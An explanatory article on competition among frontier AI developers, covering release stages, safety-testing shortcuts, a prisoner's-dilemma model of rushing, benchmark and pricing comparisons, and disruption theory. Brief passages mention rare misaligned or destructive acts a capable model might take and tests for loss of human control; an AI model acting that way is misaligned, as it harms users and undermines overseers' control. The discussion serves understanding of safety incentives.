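# How AI Developers Analyse Their Competitors, and How Rivalry Affects Safety Testing

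## Competing AI developers and the path from training to release

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, so each tracks which models the others release and when, what they charge, how many people use their products, and what they might do next. Regularly collecting and comparing this information is called competitor analysis, and companies in every industry do it. In the AI industry it matters for safety because new models need safety testing, in which the developer or outsiders it commissions check for dangerous abilities, misuse and unwanted behaviour. This testing takes time, and a company that expects a rival to release a model next week has a reason to want it finished sooner.

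### Products and companies

A model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that computers adjust during training until the system produces useful text, code or images. A developer can sell other companies access to the model through a programming interface, which lets their software send it requests, and charge them by the amount of text processed. It can also offer a chat application such as ChatGPT, free or by subscription, or a coding agent, a program that uses the model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. Or it can publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model. A developer can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, but it cannot recall published weights once other people have copied them.

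The main competitors as of December 2026 are these:

| Developer | Models | How they mostly reach users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Programming interface, the coding agent Claude Code, a chat application |
| OpenAI | GPT | ChatGPT, programming interface, the coding agent Codex |
| Google | Gemini | Search, phones, office software, Google's cloud |
| Meta | Llama | Downloadable weights, assistants inside Meta's own apps |
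| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok | A chat application and the social network X |
| Amazon | Nova | Amazon's cloud, beside other companies' models |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral | Downloadable weights, programming interface |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba (China) | DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen | Downloadable weights, low-priced programming interfaces |

Who leads depends on the measure. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. He also gave Anthropic 55% of business spending on language models through APIs, a figure from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Pejic sees the race as between Anthropic and Google, and discounts OpenAI mainly for its losses. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the leading companies,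 had also called the field a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, which were level on model scores. The order behind the leaders is also unsettled. US companies and policymakers fear that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### From training to release

AI models go through similar stages between training and release, though the details vary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes these stages in some detail. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. Developers could save time at every stage. The process allows the shortcuts described below, but this does not show that any company took them.

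Training comes first and has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, in this case public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that behaves as the developer wants. A company in a hurry could filter its data less or cut post-training short. The model would then have more unwanted behaviours, and the company would depend on later stages to catch them.

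Next, the company's own staff start using the model. Early results had suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting employees use it widely, the first time it had done so. The review was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. Staff got access on 24 February. Skipping the review would have saved a day, but the model would then have started working on the company's infrastructure without that check.

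A developer can use a model to speed up its own work before releasing it to the public. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it used Mythos Preview "heavily" for coding and for generating data while the general public had no access to it. Internal use also produces safety evidence, because employees report odd behaviour and automated monitors check the records of what the model did. For Mythos Preview, six weeks passed between first internal use and the system card. A shorter period means fewer hours of realistic work in which problems can appear and be noticed.

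Formal safety testing overlaps with both of these stages. Developers test successive snapshots of a model as training goes on, sometimes including a version without safeguards, to see what the model can do when nothing holds it back. For Mythos Preview, outside groups, some of them government bodies, also ran tests on hacking, on loss of human control, on harmful manipulation and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A developer can save time here by running fewer tests or giving outsiders less time with the model. It can also test an early snapshot while training continues, but then the results describe a model slightly different from the one customers get. (Anthropic says its card covers the final snapshot unless it states otherwise.)

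Brief testing is most likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something destructive once in every 1,000 sessions, the chance that it never does so in 500 test sessions is about 61%. With 5,000 sessions, the chance falls below 1%. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by nearly every measure, but warned that rare misaligned acts by such a capable system could be very concerning.

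The United States has added an optional step before release. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of new models. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A clause in the order rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) still advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains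 hidden*. A company that declines to take part can release its model up to a month sooner, but it misses classified tests that it cannot run itself.

Safeguards are the protections a developer adds around a model once it knows what the model can do. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Fable 5 as the version for general use. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect requests on subjects such as hacking or biology. Anthropic sends requests that trigger the hacking classifiers to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and goes only to vetted partners. Building classifiers and having people try to break them takes time, and a developer that cuts this work short won't know how easily a determined user can get past them.

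Developers can also fix some problems without retraining, which is much faster. Tests found that some of the June model's answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm were worse than before. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions that its chat application gives the model, and left the correction in training to future releases. But this change doesn't help people who use the model through another company's product.

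A system card takes work to produce, and a developer can shorten it or publish it after the model is on sale. Outsiders then have less information for checking the company's judgement, or get it too late to matter. Cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card the day after it appeared, and on 25 June it changed a line in the Fable card's summary that had rated one risk "low" although the body rated it "very low".

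The last stage is release, which a company can do in steps. Because of the results of its hacking tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of organisations, so that they could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said in a footnote that its safety framework, its published rules on which test results require which safeguards, had not required this. The restriction was therefore voluntary, and another company with the same results could have decided differently. Releasing a model to everyone at once brings in revenue sooner, but defenders then get no time to repair flaws before attackers can use the model too.

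### Competition, race and arms race

In ordinary competition, several sellers want the same buyers. A seller can do well by being cheaper or more reliable, and can survive coming second. A race is a narrower kind of competition, in which finishing first is valuable enough that each party gives up something else it values, such as safety, for speed. An arms race is a race between adversaries, usually states, in which each side builds up weapons because the other does, and neither ends up safer despite the expense.

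Whether AI developers are in a race depends on how much they gain by coming first, and the evidence on that is mixed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" and that a winner-take-all market was unlikely. Buyers also have alternatives. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the chief executive of one technology firm called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open models were as good. Together, these reports suggest tough competition rather than a winner-take-all race.

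Other evidence points to a race. Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies avoid the word in public, but he thinks it plainly fits. The goals he lists include artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Self-improvement would make first place much more valuable, because a small lead could grow by itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. That is a critic's paraphrase of a filing written for investors. If it is right, the same models are both products in a fairly normal market and steps in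 a highly unusual contest.

The term "arms race" only partly describes competition between these companies. It fits where each one speeds up because the others do. But unlike states in an arms race, AI companies have customers. Anthropic gets around 80% of its revenue from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, and business customers can leave a supplier they no longer trust. People can also sue a company whose product harms them, which they can seldom do to a foreign state.

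The companies also depend on one another more than hostile states would accept. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre in Memphis, under a contract that runs to May 2029. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation by an investment site, takes this figure from SpaceX's share filing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also lists SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers of computing capacity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports larger commitments from the final prospectus. Anthropic must pay at least $121 billion to Google by 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses what it has paid for.

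Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic. At the share sale in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. When a business picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale, but it may collect the fee and it owns part of Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that these partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The partners are unusually well placed to analyse Anthropic, which also warned that they can see its prices on their platforms and may learn things about its operations that help their own models.

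### Two companies and one choice

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show simply why companies might hurry when none of them wants to. Suppose companies A and B are about to finish similar models. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to test fully or to hurry. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the market is worth 10. If both test fully or both hurry, they get 5 each. If only one hurries, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Every hurried release also costs each company 1, through accidents, lawsuits and buyers who lose trust in AI products generally.

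| | B tests fully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A hurries | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B tests fully, A gets 5 by testing and 7 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by testing and 3 by hurrying. Hurrying is better by 2 either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both therefore hurry and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had tested fully.

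This is a prisoner's dilemma because each company does best by hurrying while the other tests (7), second best if both test (5), third best if both hurry (3), and worst by testing while the other hurries (1). A promise to test does not solve this unless someone can check and enforce it, because each company still gains by breaking its word. Employees of several AI companies described much the same problem in a public letter in the summer of 2026.

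When A hurries, it takes 3 in sales from B and causes 1 in damage to each company, so A gains 2 and B loses 4. The problem is that A does not count B's loss. The table also omits harm to the public. Including it would make the bottom right cell look worse but would not change either company's reasoning.

It would change if the companies themselves stood to lose more. If each hurried release did 4 in damage to both of them instead of 1, hurrying would gain A 3 in sales but lose it 4 in damage. A would then test fully whatever B did, and there would be no dilemma. People who agree that developers are under pressure can therefore still disagree about whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the label for a classic nuclear arms race but rejects it for AI.

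The example also assumes that the two companies are in equal positions, choose once and at the same time, compete for a prize of fixed size, and can go faster only by testing less. More detailed models of races relax these assumptions.

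## How developers track rival products

The two companies in the example above knew the exact payoff of each choice, but real developers have to estimate how good a rival's next model will be, when it will come out and how many customers would leave for it. They make these estimates through competitor analysis. Managers who overestimate how far ahead a rival is may cut safety testing short in response.

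### What developers collect

Benchmark scores, which compare models on a fixed set of tasks, are the easiest evidence to get. Amazon published an unusually full comparison on 1 December 2026, when it released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and other long tasks. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares 13 models on 12 benchmarks. Amazon took some of the scores from independent leaderboards and produced the others by running its rivals' models itself. None of the benchmarks measures safety, so a manager who relies on a table like this can see which models lead at coding but not how carefully their developers tested them.

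Preference leaderboards measure what users like. On Chatbot Arena, one of the most popular, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, warns that developers can end up with models that fit the formats and subjects popular on the site better than they fit real work.

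Revenue is harder to track because private companies publish little, but analysts can estimate it from small disclosures. Anthropic's S-1, the registration document for its share sale, went public on 26 October 2026 without third-quarter results. However, an editor at Fortune noticed a statement in it that revenue had reached 86 times the level of the fourth quarter of 2024. Revenue in that earlier quarter was $197 million, so *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) put the third quarter of 2026 at roughly $16.9 billion. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion, which is within 1% of that estimate. OpenAI has filed nothing comparable, so analysts depend on leaks and on remarks such as its finance chief's statement to investors in August that business customers now bring in more revenue than consumers do.

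Developers publish their prices, usually per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job, so a low price per token can still produce a high bill. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, accounts for this by totalling the cost of running each model through the same tests. The total was about $662 for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Pro, $817 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*.

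Hands-on tests reveal behaviour that benchmark scores miss, such as whether a model follows instructions closely or asks before doing something awkward. But these tests are slow, and models change quickly. When Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) compared coding models on 24 April in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, they counted new releases in at least eleven model families since early February. They judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 materially better than all other models at some tasks.

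To anticipate a rival's future products, analysts look at hiring, chip purchases and hints about releases. A run of job advertisements for speech engineers may mean that a voice product is coming. The computing power a company has contracted for limits how large a model it can train and how many customers it can serve. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Amazon has announced that its Trainium4 chip, due in the second half of 2027, will have ten times the computing power of its current one. These signals are a better guide to what a rival could do than to what it will do, because chips that train models can also serve customers, and a company may announce plans partly to impress investors or discourage rivals.

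### From scores to a lead in months

The analysis usually produces a comparison table first. A few rows from Amazon's table show how much the choice of test matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, Opus 5.5 is a current Claude model, and Opus 4.8 is from the previous Claude generation.

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
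| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 40.8 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public science test) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 9.0 | 61.2 |
| GDPval-AA (public test of professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |

Ergo beats every other open-weight model in the full table on all three of Amazon's private tests. On the nine public tests, Kimi comes first among the open models eight times and Ergo once. Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective measure because it keeps them out of training, while public tasks may have leaked into any model's training data. Ergo may also do well on the private tests because Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses and built the model with similar work in mind. An outside ranking of models on agent tasks looks more like the public results, placing Ergo fourth among open models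 and 32nd overall (EconoTimes, *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108*, 2026).

The choice of rivals matters too. Amazon's table contains no Google model, and it includes GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Outside tables also involve choices. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Nova 2.0 Lite* gives separate indexes for law, medicine, engineering and economics, but all four include the same three tests. A model that is good at those three will score higher in every index, which a reader could mistake for four independent successes.

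Managers often want to know how many months they are ahead of or behind a rival. To estimate this, an analyst picks a test, finds when the leader's public models first reached the follower's present score, and counts the months since. On AI SWE, Amazon's Ergo scores 65.4, above the 55.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was out by 24 April, but below GPT-6 Astra's 80.8. OpenAI's public models therefore passed Ergo's level at some point after April, so Amazon's lag behind OpenAI on this test is at most a little over seven months. This agrees with what Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive who presented Ergo, said at the launch. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that DeSantis called it "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but ahead of the best from a few months earlier.

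The lag is different in other rows. On DeepSWE, Ergo is ahead of Opus 5.5. On GDPval-AA it is slightly behind even Opus 4.8, although a gap of 0.3 points is too small to mean much. On the science test it is well ahead of the previous generation but 40 points behind Opus 5.5. "Seven months behind" therefore describes one pair of companies on one test, and the figure loses most of its information if a company uses it in planning without naming the test.

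### What a solved task costs

Analysts also plot price against performance. A model is worth considering if no other model is both cheaper and better, and these models form a curve. On Amazon's private coding test, Ergo solved more tasks than Kimi at a lower average cost per task ($1.41 versus $1.58), so Kimi is not on the curve. Opus 5.5 is on it because it solved the most tasks.

How Ergo compares with Opus 5.5 is less obvious. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertised Ergo as 3.5 times as fast on this test at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). But Ergo solved 65% of the tasks at the first attempt and Opus 85%, and a buyer wants solved tasks, not attempts. The cost of a solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Taking the cost of one Opus attempt as 1:

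- Opus 5.5: 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18
- Ergo: 0.1 ÷ 0.65 = 0.15

Ergo's cost advantage over Opus shrinks from 10 times per attempt to about 7.6 times per solved task. A solved task costs about $2.16 with Ergo. If an Ergo attempt costs exactly a tenth as much as an Opus attempt, Opus costs about $14.10 per attempt and about $16.50 per solved task.

Amazon's "cost per task" of $1.41 is consistent with a charge for tokens alone. Ergo writes about 400 tokens a second on Amazon's machines, so it would produce about 343,000 tokens if it wrote without pause for the average 14.3 minutes. At $3 per million tokens, that output would cost $1.03, leaving $0.38 for the text Ergo reads. This is only a plausibility check, but if the figure does cover only tokens, it excludes the time of the engineers who set the task, check the result and fix errors.

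The tenfold gap is also unlikely to hold for every job. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, against $1 and $3 for Ergo, so list prices alone would make it four to seven times as expensive. The rest of the gap presumably arose because Opus used more tokens on Amazon's tasks. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien tested both models on a different job, producing titles, links and a summary from a podcast transcript. Opus cost $1.04, three to five times as much as Ergo, which cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and wrote 23% more tokens. Opus delivered 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, and it asked whether to leave out a personal matter about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. Bien thought the difference was worth paying for. He ran each model only once, so his test shows that the gap can be much smaller than tenfold but doesn't establish its usual size.

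The biggest omission is the cost of finishing the tasks a model fails. Suppose a company has 100 tasks like those in Amazon's test, and its engineers must do any that the model fails. Ergo would cost $141 and leave them about 35 tasks, while Opus would cost about $1,410 and leave about 15. The company would therefore pay an extra $1,269 for 20 more solved tasks, or about $63 each. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, Opus is cheaper overall when a failed task would take the engineer more than about 38 minutes, as many programming tasks do.

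Running Ergo twice would cost the company a fifth as much as using Opus. If failures were purely random, the two attempts would solve 88% of the tasks, slightly more than Opus. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Someone also has to find out which attempts worked. Automatic checks can do this at little expense in some kinds of software work. Elsewhere a person has to read the result, and an unnoticed error may cost far more than either model. On these figures, Ergo threatens Anthropic most in routine work that is easy to check.

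### When suppliers and investors are also rivals

Comparing products leaves out companies that can hurt a developer in other ways. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, proposed a wider check in 1979, which business schools still teach as the five forces. He argued that a company's profits depend on its existing rivals, on newcomers, on substitutes (different products that do the same job), and on how hard its suppliers and its buyers can bargain. Applied to Anthropic in December 2026, it looks like this:

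| Force | Who exerts it on Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Existing rivals | OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI |
| Newcomers | Start-ups with cheap models, such as Thinking Machines Lab |
| Substitutes | Open-weight models that customers run themselves |
| Suppliers | Google, Amazon and xAI, which provide computing |
| Buyers | Businesses that can switch models, and the cloud marketplaces where many of them shop |

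Porter's scheme works best when each company has one role. Amazon and Google each have several, including part-owner of Anthropic, so Anthropic can't judge Amazon by the quality of Ergo alone.

Amazon competes with Anthropic while also selling its models. It released its own model, Ergo, on 1 December and widened its sale of Claude the next day. *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude on AWS equipment inside their own data centres and build Claude agents that stay within AWS. Amazon earns money from hosting whichever model a customer picks, and having its own model gives it more bargaining power. If Anthropic asked for a larger share of the revenue from Amazon's marketplace, Amazon could steer customers to Ergo. Anyone may run Ergo without paying a licence fee, but a company with more than $20 million in revenue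 over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Amazon before selling it as a hosted service. That makes it harder for a large cloud competitor to take the weights and undercut Amazon with them.

Amazon also has a financial reason for restraint, because badly damaging Anthropic would reduce the value of its shares and perhaps cost it some of the computing payments that Anthropic has promised. It can't direct Anthropic's strategy as a shareholder, because its shares carry no votes. Such shares generally gain a vote only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

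A list of threats ranks rivals, usually by how much business they could take, how likely that is and how soon it could happen. Based on public facts, Anthropic's list would probably start with OpenAI, which sells to the same businesses. Forlini cites a report in The Information that software engineers are turning to OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts. Amazon and Google might come next, because Anthropic would need years to replace them as suppliers. Ergo would rank lower, based on its present scores. Analysts could reasonably order the list differently, and their ranking would affect whether the company focuses more on tracking OpenAI's release dates or on its supplier contracts.

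### What companies write about their rivals

Developers seldom publish their analyses of competitors, but share sales and lawsuits make some of this material public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in the S-1, the filing for Anthropic's share sale, cover risks. These include competition, some of it from Anthropic's own partners. Anthropic also warned investors that its growth "may decline significantly and more rapidly than we anticipate".

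These passages are poor evidence of which rivals worry Anthropic most. A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of, since investors may sue over one it left out. The filing is more useful to Anthropic's competitors. They can see that the company had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and could therefore afford a long price war. Anthropic is also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which designated it a supply-chain risk. A rival's sales staff could immediately use Anthropic's warning in the filing that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in contracts.

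OpenAI wrote its strategy paper for ChatGPT for internal use, so it had less reason to write for lawyers. The paper became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The exhibit list in U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2025) lists it as "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", dated 2 December 2024. Much of the text is blacked out, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed* notes. The visible text describes a plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" through which people would use the internet.

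OpenAI defined its competitors much more broadly than Amazon did in its table of models. 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* identified Apple's assistant Siri as a target. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, OpenAI also counted human interaction as competition. Someone who wants advice might ask a friend instead of ChatGPT, which makes the friend a substitute in Porter's terms. OpenAI's paper is two years old and is little guide to which rivals worry the company today, but it shows that the company defined rivals by the job a user wants done rather than by the type of product.

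Such papers can also be useful to rivals. ETCentric's *OpenAI Seeks to Make ChatGPT New Gateway to the Internet* observes that OpenAI's plan to replace Google's browser and search engine helped Google argue, in its defence against a monopoly charge, that it faced competition. Google had been examining that competition internally for some time. Another exhibit is a Google presentation from May 2024 titled "Are LLMs impacting Search usage?" (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT). OpenAI gave a presentation in June 2024 called "Why are we solving 'Search'?", and in August one of its staff emailed Google under the subject "OpenAI and Google Search API". The titles suggest that, within a few months, OpenAI was both planning a competing search engine and discussing access to Google's.

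### Where the measurements fail

Some errors arise because companies choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. This practice raises scores even if every version is equally good, because each score is partly luck and the developer keeps the highest. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, a gap that size would imply a 64% win rate between two equal models. The researchers then entered several private versions on the real site and confirmed that doing so gave an advantage, even when the models were identical or nearly so.

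A competitor that takes such a score at face value will wrongly believe that its rival is ahead. If it hurries to catch up, it gives up testing time unnecessarily. It can check the score by running both models on its own tasks, as Amazon did, though it then has to avoid choosing tasks that favour its own model.

Scores also depend on the test setup, meaning the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified that score. With the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to a review by Mowshowitz that month. So OpenAI leads if each customer builds the best setup for the model it buys, and Anthropic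 leads if everyone uses the same setup. Both comparisons are valid, but an analyst has to know which is closer to how customers work.

Safeguards can also distort scores. Anthropic diverts some requests to an older model, so a rival that tests Fable on hacking tasks may be partly measuring that older model. Several independent testers ran into this problem with Fable 5. It may also have affected Amazon's results on AI SWE, where Fable 5.2 scored 78.7 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, although Fable is more capable on many other tests. The gap could also reflect an ordinary difference in the two models' strengths.

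The hardest problem is that rivals have models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview more than three months before the general public got a comparable model. The best public Claude that competitors could measure themselves against in March was therefore a model that Anthropic's engineers had already replaced.

The same gap can make a company overestimate its own position. Suppose two developers are level, and each has an internal model three months ahead of its public one. If each compares its internal model with the other's public model, both will conclude that they lead by three months. Comparing only public models avoids this error, but it doesn't show who will be ahead next quarter. An analyst has to guess that from the rival's past delays, its computing capacity and what its employees accidentally reveal. A cautious analyst will guess high,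 since the company may lose customers if it underestimates a rival but will only seem well prepared if it overestimates one. The rival can't easily correct a guess that is too high, because it would have to show what it has, and it may prefer to be overestimated.

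## How developers judge disruptive entrants

Established companies have often lost markets to newcomers whose first products were worse than theirs. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, called this disruptive innovation, and many managers and investors use his theory to decide which weak-looking rivals deserve attention. Anthropic could therefore be wrong to ignore Ergo just because it trails the best closed models on most of Amazon's own tests. Christensen also argued that companies speed up at once when a newcomer goes after their best customers, but tend to react late or never when it starts elsewhere.

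### Christensen's theory

Good companies listen to their most demanding customers, who are usually the most profitable, and keep improving the product for them. Eventually the product does more than many other buyers need, which Christensen called overshoot. A newcomer can then enter at the low end of the market with something cheaper that is good enough for the buyers who need least, as discount shops did. Or it can create a new market among people who had no product at all. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) gives the example of Xerox, which sold large, expensive photocopiers to corporations while school librarians and bowling-league organisers made do with carbon paper. In the late 1970s other companies began selling small copiers to those people, and gradually built a major position in Xerox's own market.

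Ignoring such a newcomer is often sensible at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established company has one free engineering team. Improving the premium product would add $50 million a year in profit. A cheap version would earn $5 million, but some premium customers would switch to it, costing the company $10 million and leaving it $5 million worse off. A newcomer with no premium customers could sell the same thing and keep the $5 million. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) add in *Disruptive Innovation* that companies build this preference for premium products into their routines. In the disk-drive industry, which Christensen studied first, budgets went to projects with high margins and known customers even where senior managers wanted to try new markets.

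The newcomer moves up because the bottom of the market gets crowded. Several cheap suppliers usually arrive together, and once the established companies leave that segment to them, they compete on price until there is little profit left. The survivors improve their products and go after the next tier of customers, who switch only when the cheaper product is good enough for them. The time this takes varies. The steelmaker Nucor needed more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest traditional steel companies, while Compaq caught up with the computer maker DEC in 12.

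A sustaining innovation, in Christensen's terms, is an improvement that existing customers already want. A newcomer that offers one is competing on quality, and the established companies fight back. In his disk-drive study, only 6% of such newcomers succeeded. Christensen and colleagues surprised many readers by classing Uber as a sustaining innovation. They reasoned that it started in a city with plenty of taxis and offered a better ride to people who already took them.

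### The checklist and four AI entrants

An analyst can turn the theory into four questions:

- Who uses the product first? A disruptive entrant starts with people whom the established company serves badly or not at all.
- What is worse about it? Something should be, by the standards of the established company's main customers.
- How fast does it improve, compared with what customers need?
- Can the established company copy it without hurting its own sales?

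A newcomer's speed is easy to misjudge because the leaders improve too. Suppose a newcomer is always L months behind the leader. Customers whose needs stay fixed can switch to the cheaper product L months after the leader first met those needs, but customers whose needs grow as fast as the leader improves can never switch. Ergo is at most a little over seven months behind OpenAI on Amazon's private coding test, so a business with a fixed set of similar tasks would have needed the expensive model for about seven months. A newcomer can therefore take a good part of the market without ever catching up, if enough customers' needs stop growing.

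| | ChatGPT against Google Search | DeepSeek R1 against OpenAI's o1 | Chinese open-weight models of 2026 against closed US models | Ergo against Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First users | People who wanted drafts and explanations, not links | Mostly people who already used such models | Businesses that want low bills or their own copy | Businesses that already buy coding agents |
| What is worse | No sources, old knowledge, invented facts | Little, in mathematics and code | Very long tasks | Very long tasks, science |
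| Speed | Fast | Level with o1 on arrival | Ahead of the previous closed generation on most tests | First of a planned series |
| Can the incumbent copy it? | Yes, at some risk to advertising | Yes | It can cut prices, but hardly give away weights | The same |
| Fit | Good on the route, poor on the outcome | Poor | Best of the four | Partial |

ChatGPT was a new-market entry when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It was a poor search engine because it could not look anything up and often invented facts, but people used it for jobs that search engines did not do, such as drafting letters and correcting code. OpenAI later added web search and so moved towards Google's main business. Google could build the same thing, since its own researchers had published the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017. But more than half of its revenue came from advertisements in search, and a complete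 answer gives people less reason to click on anything. The case fits Christensen's pattern except in its outcome. Google examined the threat early and put AI answers above its results in 2024, and its search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, according to Alphabet's annual reports.

DeepSeek's R1 looks more like Uber. Released in January 2025, it is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and charged $2.19 per million tokens written, compared with $60 for o1. R1 mostly wasn't disruptive in Christensen's sense, though many people called it that because share prices fell. It was about as good as o1 by the same standards and appealed to the same customers. The free app did attract some low-end users who would never have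 paid for o1, but R1 competed mainly on quality and price.

The Chinese open-weight models of 2026 fit the pattern of a disruptive entrant better, because they are clearly worse at something that demanding customers pay for. Amazon's comparison includes two of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.AI's GLM 5.3. On the public coding test DeepSWE, Kimi beat every closed model in the table, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1, GLM 9.7 and Fable 72.6. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap between the top Chinese and US models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A single percentage is of little use to a buyer when the gap varies this much between tests.

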